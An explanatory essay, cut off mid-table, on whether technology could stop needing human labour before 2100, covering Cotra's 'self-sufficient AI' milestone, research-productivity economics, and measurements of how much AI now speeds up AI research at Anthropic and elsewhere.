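# Will technology stop needing human labour this century?

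## What it means for technology not to need human labour

Technology has always needed people to design, build, run and repair it. Machines have taken over a growing part of this work since the Industrial Revolution, and artificial intelligence (AI) has recently begun to take over some of the research as well. Whether the need for people could end altogether before 2100 is an open question, and informed forecasters' estimates differ by decades. The question is hard to answer partly because it is easy to ask vaguely. A factory with nobody on the floor may still depend on thousands of people elsewhere, from the miners who dig its ores to the crews who maintain its power lines.

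One way to see how technology depends on human labour is to ask what would stop, and in what order, if every human died tomorrow but all the machines were left intact.

### If every human died tomorrow

Electricity would fail first. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, a power engineer who answered readers' questions for the newspaper column The Straight Dope, estimated how long the power supply in the United States and Canada would last unattended. At an average coal plant, an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, and bulldozers have to keep refilling bunkers that hold roughly 8 to 24 hours of coal. Many such plants would shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas turbines need less attention, but the pipelines that feed them would probably hold their pressure for only one to three days. A nuclear plant might run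 for a few days to a week, and a hydroelectric dam for days or weeks. But all these plants share a grid, and when enough of them shut down, the rest, including the dams, go down too. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and that most of both countries would lose power within 24.

That estimate is an expert's guess, not a simulation, made when coal supplied about half of American electricity. Still, National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also gave fossil-fuel plants 24 hours and described the same cascade. Other systems would fail after the grid. Crews pump 13 million gallons of water out of New York's subway even on a dry day, and the science writer Alan Weisman, in Scientific American's *An Earth Without People* (2007), expected heavy flooding in the city within 48 hours.

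If people disappeared, AI would not keep running for long. Most data centre operators rely on diesel generators when the grid fails, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). Tier III, a widely used design standard, calls for 12 hours of fuel, according to Flexential's *Data center tier comparison chart*. National Geographic estimated that most untended generators would run for one or two days.

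Even if the power stayed on, the next failure would take years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI at about five to seven years, after which somebody has to make new ones. The GPU supply chain is among the most complicated in existence, and much of the knowledge needed to run it is in engineers' heads. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discussed this in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

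If robots could also make every chip and cable to today's designs, the system might run for a long time. But eventually a mine would run out or the climate would shift, and something would have to invent a substitute.

So all human work would stop at the same moment, but machines can go longer without some kinds of work than others. They can go hours or days without *maintenance* (running, fuelling and repairing what already exists), years without *production* (making further machines, with all their parts and materials), and perhaps decades without *development* (finding new designs and methods).

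Technological autonomy is the degree to which technology can be developed, produced and maintained without human labour. Completion is the point at which none of this work needs human labour. People might still take part after completion, much as they still play chess, but all of the work would continue if they didn't.

Autonomy comes in degrees, and it can be high in one kind of work and absent in another. According to National Geographic, a local grid of solar panels and batteries with automatic controls could run for days, weeks or possibly years with nobody in charge. But it could not make another solar panel. An AI on a solar-powered chip, with a couple of robots to strip dead machines for spares, would be more autonomous, but it would still depend on a stock of machines that people had left behind.

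The thought experiment is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in June 1863 in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, the writer Samuel Butler said that "were mankind to cease, the machines would be as badly off or even worse", since people fed, mended and bred them. He still expected machines to rule the world. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, traces the idea through Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where machines reproduce in groups and no single machine has to copy itself, to George Eliot, who in 1879 imagined machines capable of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction". These writers were thinking about how machines could be maintained and produced without people. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could also take over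 their own development. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, which could do the same in turn. The first such machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good said such a machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

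### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra, who works at the AI testing organisation METR, gave the thought experiment its current form in January 2026 in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She wanted to replace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which was so loosely defined that people already disagreed about whether existing systems qualified. Her milestone is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself until it reached hard physical limits if every human suddenly died.

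The conditions get harder to meet the longer the AI population has to last. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that sustains them, which with today's hardware would take many robots to maintain power lines and buildings. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient and run more copies on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need more chips, which would mean mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers, and constructing new buildings and power plants. To keep growing over many orders of magnitude, they would need new science, since they would have to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out, deal with their own pollution, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says that no current AI has such abilities.

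Cotra's definition requires that the robots already exist, as well as AI capable of using them to do the work. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed a similar test for AGI, but his assumes the robots are available. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he asked whether the AI could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared and it had robot bodies to work with. Cotra's requirement matters if AI could run the building and upkeep of power plants but people had kept that work for themselves. After the catastrophe, the AIs might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed, though she allows that they might find some clever way round it.

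She considers this dependence on deployment a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to rush to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the world, and the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

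Self-sufficient AI is narrower than completion. It covers only the technology that the AIs themselves need, so hospitals and house-building could still need people long after it arrived. How much narrower is unclear. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, pointed out that chips and energy are difficult to separate from the mining, logistics and thousands of components further upstream. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would have to do most of that upstream work.

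Weaker versions of the milestone are defined by how many people a given AI population still needs and how skilled they have to be. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions, and she would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them. Near the end, she expects a period when robots are everywhere, a few people still do odd jobs, and there is no clear way to tell whether those people are indispensable. She thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

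### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three thresholds on the way to such a point. Each is defined by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people left it. She argues that in every major sector so far, output would have fallen to zero. Farmers have far better machines than they had in the year 1000, but without farmers the machines would stand idle and everybody would still starve.

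*Adequacy* is the first point at which removing the people would cut output by less than 100 per cent, because machines can barely keep production going by themselves. *Parity* is the point at which removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. *Supremacy* is the point at which removing the people would raise output. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human paired with a computer can do no better than defer to it at every move.

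The losses from removing people and from removing machines can add up to more than 100 per cent, because each makes the other more productive. Without modern machinery, farm yields would fall by well over 90 per cent, on Cotra's estimate, and without people they would fall by 100 per cent. In the table below, normal output is 100. The farming row follows her estimate, and the other figures are invented for illustration.

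| Stage | Output without people | Output without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | below 10 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 10 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 2 |

At parity in this example, output still drops by 60 per cent without people. Cotra had earlier used a stricter definition of the "full automation" of AI research, under which the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent. She admits that the figure is arbitrary and warns that changing the definition can double or triple a forecast of a few years.

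She applies the thresholds mainly to AI research and AI production, because she expects them to set the pace for every other sector. AI production includes the whole supply chain, including chip factories, their equipment makers and power plants. Adequacy in AI production is close to self-sufficient AI. She judged that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had not quite reached adequacy in AI research, because without human help they would get stuck and progress would halt within weeks. She was not certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing bad code for years might advance the frontier a little. Nobody is likely to find out, because no company would hand its research over to barely adequate agents.

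### What the definitions leave apart

A task is automatable once machines could do it at least as well as people at no greater cost, and automated once they actually do it. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) divides the path between the two into four stages, using programming as its example. Models improve; companies build products, such as coding agents, that let workers use the models' abilities; early adopters learn by trial and error which ways of working hold up; and then whole organisations change their structure. Each stage can take a different length of time. Cotra's "couple of years" is a claim about the AI industry, which she describes as lightly regulated and keen on new technology, so it is a poor guide to hospitals or builders.

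Technology could also stop needing human labour while employers still had good reason to hire people. If machines were only adequate at every task, they could keep technology going without people, but slowly and at great expense.

Independence from labour also differs from independence from human control, ownership or demand. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thought this would become possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people. Such an AI would have control but still depend entirely on human labour, which is roughly the future that Butler foresaw. It is equally conceivable that a chain of mines and factories could need no workers but still belong to shareholders, make only what customers order, and shut down when its owners choose.

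It matters how much of the production chain a claim about automation covers, because an AI company could replace all its researchers and still depend on the people who run the power station. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion as separate developments. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider only software and argue that AI which automates AI research could speed up progress a great deal. That could be true even if people still mined the quartz needed to make chips. Cotra expects automated research to lead to automated physical work as well, by producing AIs that learn physical skills from far less data. The main job would then be to build enough robots and put them to work, but this further prediction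 needs its own evidence.

### Feedback loops, elasticity and the labour share

A *feedback loop* is a process whose output becomes an input to its next round, as when AI improves the research that produces AI. If each round makes the researching system 10 per cent better, two rounds make it 21 per cent better and ten rounds about 159 per cent. But a loop does not guarantee an explosion. If the gains halve each round, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total improvement never gets much past 21 per cent.

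Which of these happens depends on how strongly output responds to each input. Economists measure this with an *elasticity*, the percentage by which output changes when one input increases by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory hires 1 per cent more researchers, buys no more computers and makes 0.4 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.4.

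The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to people for their work. If a country's income is 100 billion dollars and 60 billion goes to workers, its labour share is 60 per cent. The labour share is only a loose measure of how much an economy needs its workers. It could fall a long way while a small number of people remained indispensable. It could also stay above zero after technology stopped needing human labour, if customers kept paying for a human teacher or cook because they liked having one.

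## Fewer workers per product, more researchers per advance

Since the Industrial Revolution, making a given product has generally taken less and less human labour, but each further advance in technology has tended to take more research than the one before. If technology stopped needing human labour altogether, that would therefore be the end of a long trend in production but not in research.

### Less work in each product

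Farming is the clearest case. Around 1800, roughly three in four American workers farmed. The US Department of Agriculture puts the share at 41 per cent in 1900 and 1.9 per cent in 2000. It has also estimated that a hundred bushels of wheat took 250 to 300 hours of work in 1830, when farmers scattered the seed by hand and cut the crop with sickles. In 1890, with horse-drawn seeders and binders, the same amount took 40 to 50 hours, and in 1987 it took about 3. A hundred bushels of corn took 75 to 90 hours in 1850 and fewer than 3 in 1987.

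These counts exaggerate the saving, because they leave out the people who make the tractors, the diesel and the fertiliser. Figures for a whole economy include most of those suppliers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models of automation, describes labour-augmenting technology as the main driver of growth. This technology raises output in the same way as extra workers would, and in developed countries it has improved by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. After 150 years at that rate, one hour of work is equivalent to almost twenty hours at the start.

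Recent American growth has been close to that pace. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), businesses outside farming raised their output at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose by only 0.1 per cent. Single quarters are noisy, but output per hour has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019.

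If hours per unit kept falling by 2 per cent a year, a typical product in 2100 would need about a quarter of the labour it needs today, but that quarter could still be indispensable. Farming already employs only 2 per cent of the American workforce, yet without those people the harvest would still fail, as in Cotra's example. The production record is therefore evidence that machines make each worker more productive, but not that they can replace every worker.

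### More research behind each advance

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) ask how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a given rate. They define research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. If 100 researchers keep a technology improving by 10 per cent a year, and it later takes 200 to achieve the same 10 per cent, research productivity has halved.

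The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chips improved steadily for decades, so their progress alone would not have revealed the growing effort behind it.

Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while its productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, so growth slowed despite the extra researchers. When research productivity falls by 5 per cent a year, research effort has to double about every 14 years to keep growth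 steady.

The study calculates the "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so money spent on laboratory equipment counts as if it had hired people. This matters for a field like chip-making, where the equipment is very expensive. The evidence that advances need more research effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that they need more human labour in exactly the same proportion.

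Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* instead questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Doubling a chip with 2,000 transistors adds 2,000, while doubling one with 50 billion adds 50 billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research has become vastly more productive. This is a fair point about the word "harder", and it shows that the size of the decline depends on what counts as one advance. But the industry still had to expand its research enormously to keep up its usual pace, and that expansion is what matters for dependence on people.

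The blog Nintil suggests that firms such as Intel may have become worse at research, in which case ideas need not have become harder to find. That could explain part of the chip result, but it is less convincing for crops, medicine and the whole economy at once. Nintil also mentions a follow-up study that applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar result.

### Where the freed labour went

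Machines can save a lot of labour in production while research absorbs more of it, because automating a task doesn't remove the need for the tasks around it. Suppose a workshop employs eight people to cut parts and two to assemble them. If a machine takes over the cutting and all ten people assemble, the workshop can make five times as many products with the same number of workers. Each product then needs a fifth of the labour, but the workshop still can't make anything without people to assemble it.

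Across whole economies, people who no longer had to farm similarly moved into factories, then into services, and some into laboratories. Trammell and Korinek note that manufacturing has come to rely more on machines in recent decades, while demand for workers in consumer services has stayed high. Machines also took over some research tasks long ago, such as calculation, but not others, such as choosing which problem to work on. The remaining tasks kept people busy as research grew more demanding.

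This also helps explain why the labour share held steady for so long. In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified the fact that it stayed roughly constant as one of the basic regularities of industrial growth. On Trammell and Korinek's account, workers and machines have been complements, meaning that a business can't easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Machines can accumulate as the economy grows, but people can't, so labour becomes the bottleneck. Inventors then have most to gain from making each worker more productive. If technology improves this way and people save a constant fraction of income, output and the stock of machines grow together, wages keep up with them, and workers' share of income doesn't change.

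The American labour share was about 65 per cent in the late 1940s. It was still 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that it had fallen to 53.8 per cent by the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since the series began in 1947. A year later, The Tribune reported a new low of 53.0 per cent. The latest figures are provisional. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) had given 52.9 per cent for the second quarter, so if 53.0 is the record, the Bureau of Labor Statistics must since have revised that figure upwards.

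A drop of almost eleven percentage points in 26 years is hard to reconcile with a constant share, but it is weak evidence that technology needs people less. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis, quoted in *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (Jayakumar, 2026), found that labour's share of US income had already reached its lowest level since the Great Depression by 2022, before generative AI was in wide use. Daily Sabah attributes the long decline to weaker unions, to companies moving well-paid factory jobs abroad and, more recently, to automation and possibly AI. When a company moves a factory from Ohio to Vietnam, American workers may lose income, but somebody still has to make the product.

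### When the supply of researchers stops growing

For most of history, more people meant more ideas. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and found that the larger the economy became, the faster it tended to grow. He describes a feedback loop in which people found better ways to grow food, the extra food supported more people, and more people came up with more ideas. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended the population trend and concluded, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since halved. As people grew richer, they had fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people.

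Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens to ideas if the population actually shrinks. His basic model has no separate class of researchers. Everyone produces goods and occasionally has a new idea, so the number of people generating ideas shrinks along with the population. The growth rate of the stock of ideas is

growth of ideas = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

where N is the number of people, A is the stock of ideas and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work: if it is below 1, doubling the number of people less than doubles the flow of ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

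In the optimistic case, ideas never get harder to find (β = 0) and nobody duplicates anyone's work (λ = 1). Suppose income per person is growing by 1 per cent a year and the population is shrinking by 1 per cent a year. Next year there are 1 per cent fewer people to have ideas, so growth falls to 0.99 per cent, then to about 0.98 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink fast enough that income never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting level.

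The estimates from Bloom and colleagues imply a much lower ceiling. Without duplication, they give a β of about 3, so once technology has doubled, it takes eight times as many people to keep it growing at the same rate. With some duplication (λ = 0.75), β is about 2. Jones calculates that in these cases income levels off only 60 to 90 per cent above where it started. He calls this the Empty Planet, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

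Jones estimates that the stock of ideas would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. His formula gives those figures if the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, and about 49 to 73 years if it shrinks by 1 per cent a year. If the population held steady, the stock of ideas would keep growing without limit, though more and more slowly.

In a version of the model where parents choose how many children to have, delay can make the problem permanent. A society that adopts the best possible policies early enough returns to growth in both population and income. If it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 per cent a year, even the best policies lead to the Empty Planet, because an extra person's ideas no longer add enough to make a larger population worthwhile. The exact threshold depends on the numbers Jones chooses for the model. He also assumes that knowledge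 is never lost. If it were, living standards would fall. Tasmania is a possible precedent, since the economist Michael Kremer noted that the stock of technology there declined over thousands of years.

If the United Nations' 2024 projections are right, the world as a whole would enter Jones's scenario only near the end of this century. They show the population growing from about 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling slightly to about 10.2 billion by 2100. Many of the countries that do the most research would get there earlier. Jones cites UN figures from 2019 that already showed more deaths than births in Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain. Fertility was 1.8 children per woman in the United States and 1.7 in China, below the slightly more than two needed for a stable population.

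The world would run short of the researchers needed to sustain growth well before its population began to fall. If research productivity keeps declining by 5 per cent a year, holding growth constant until 2100 would take nearly forty times today's research effort, while the UN expects the world's population to grow by only about a quarter.

A larger share of those people could go into research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on how many talented researchers the world may have missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women from inventing. This could help for decades, but the gain runs out. The same post cites his estimate that temporary changes account for about 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. These changes include longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research,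 neither of which can increase for ever.

Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he names several developments that could lead to a different outcome. Groups with high birth rates might come to make up more of the population, or medicine might bring deaths close to zero. Automation and AI might also improve the production of ideas enough for living standards to keep rising while the population falls.

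Production has needed less labour per unit for two centuries, while development has needed more research effort per advance for as long as anyone has measured it. If both trends continue to 2100, a few people will make the goods and a great many will look for the next improvement, or improvement will slow because there are too few researchers. For technology to develop without people, machines would have to take over research tasks faster than research becomes more demanding. That would be a change of direction, and nothing in the record up to the 2010s shows it happening.

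## How much of AI research AI now does

Since about 2025, AI companies have been using AI to do more and more of their own research. If this goes far enough, it could end the long trend towards needing more researchers for each advance. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic can see its own research better than any outsider can, but the figures also make the product it sells look good.

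### From a question to the next experiment

At AI companies, people still choose most research questions. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says people still have the advantage in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Those sessions come from many occupations, so they are only indirect evidence about AI researchers.

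AI now does most of the next step, writing the code. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about its quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude can also find faults. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

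People still review the code, but they can't read it as fast as Claude writes it, so Anthropic has Claude do some of the reviewing too. In a retrospective test, Claude's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of the company's website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs.

AI is also good at running experiments once somebody has fixed the goal and the way to score it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, collects several tests of this in his newsletter (Clark, in *Automating AI Research*). In CORE-Bench, an AI has to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 per cent in September 2024 to 95.5 per cent in December 2025. In PostTrainBench, an AI has to train a small existing model further to improve its scores on a set of tests. By April 2026, models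 trained by the best AI systems scored 25 to 28 per cent, while those trained by professional researchers scored 51 per cent.

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These comparisons with earlier models and with people are more informative than the 52-fold figure itself, which depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with and shouldn't be expected in real training.

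After an experiment, someone has to work out what the result means and what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude models on this using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models the work up to that moment and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea was better than the researcher's. Mythos Preview, one of the models tested, won 64 per cent of the time, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

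If a researcher makes 10 bad decisions out of 100, then at those rates the AI would suggest a better idea in about 6 of the 10 bad cases and 18 of the 90 good ones, or 24 in all. It would be useful to consult but a poor replacement for the researcher.

AI has also carried out most of a project by itself. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, a strong model that reached 70 under weak supervision would have closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.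 The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Kirgis and colleagues used human judges instead in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but the contrast with Anthropic's project suggests that agents do much better when they can use a score to measure their progress.

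How much this matters depends on what drives AI research. Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most of the time researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is good at that work. Even if he is right, somebody has to decide when a line of work is no longer worth pursuing, and the tests above give little reason to trust AI to do that yet.

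### What the companies count

Code is the easiest part of research to measure. Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent is the share of lines in its production code that it can trace to Claude. This is a cautious count, since some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. The share had passed 90 per cent by September 2026, according to the stock-market filing described in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

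Writing code is only part of a research project, so AI's share of the code is not its share of the research. The amount of code per engineer has grown even more. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic added 8 times as much per day as in 2024, and the filing gives an average of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic called the first figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa still argues, in a note published by METR, that on standard economic assumptions an eightfold rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of the company's researchers. The later jump to 45 times probably has more to do with code becoming easier to produce than with more research getting done.

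In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index grades research work on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, where it "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

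Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, which would make the rise slightly steeper. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, so even the work that Claude leads still has a human supervisor. The index is therefore no evidence that any of the research could continue without people.

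The index has other weaknesses. Anthropic builds it from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check, and uses its own models to do the rating. The quarter of the work done by AI may also account for much less than a quarter of the value, since people are likely to hand over to AI the tasks that are easiest to explain.

Hours worked are no better as a measure, because they count the time agents spend running, whether or not anything useful comes of it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the hours worked by Anthropic's agents first exceeded those worked by its staff in March 2026, and that by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Agents also spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. The share of sessions devoted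 to setting up and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week, according to a Russian account of the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026).

Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its technical teams grew too, although the share of beginners among new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. AI may not be the only reason for that fall, because the company was also expanding and reorganising. Each worker now produces more, as happened in farming and manufacturing, but so far the company has wanted more workers.

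In September 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced that by its own measurements it had met its goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by that month. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI has also reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding, which shows how heavily it relies on its agents but doesn't measure how much they discover.

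### How much faster the research goes

*Uplift* is how many times more a researcher or engineer achieves with AI than without it. Most estimates come from asking people, and the answers vary widely. In March 2026 the median answer among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was about 4. In a METR survey, the answers were only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat below 4, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

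Survey results also depend on how a company asks. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more precise answer options. By October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their uplift at around 12, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence.

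Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, Anthropic as a whole would not move 12 times as fast. Suppose 60 of a project's 100 hours go to tasks that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other 40 go to waiting for training runs and deciding what the results mean. The 60 hours shrink to 5, so the project takes 45 hours instead of 100, which is about 2.2 times as fast.

A better approach is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic doing this, with access to internal data and results from unreleased models, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It mainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95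 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other sources of error, METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, but that the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits what Anthropic believed in August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), which was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

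Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research rose during the autumn. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of 1.5 times or more. The report on Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the rise in estimates does not show that research sped up from month to month.

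METR's results range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that AI could get better at optimising AI benchmarks without improving as much at the wider range of tasks that people pay for.

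Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

The result still matters somewhat, because several informed observers had expected less. In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. It is now fairly likely that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though nobody can say with much confidence by how much. Most of the help still comes from AI assisting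 researchers, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

### The apple-picking model

A faster pace might not last. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements in AI to apples on a tree. An AI agent is like a robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach the whole tree. Their equation for the share of apples still on the tree is

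apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low branches, where both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, where only people can.

Suppose that there are 100 apples, 60 of them within the robot's reach. Each day the robot picks half of the low apples that are left, and a person picks a tenth of all the apples that are left. A day's work costs the same for either. If each worked alone, the number of apples left would be:

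| Days of work | Robot alone | Person alone |
|---|---|---|
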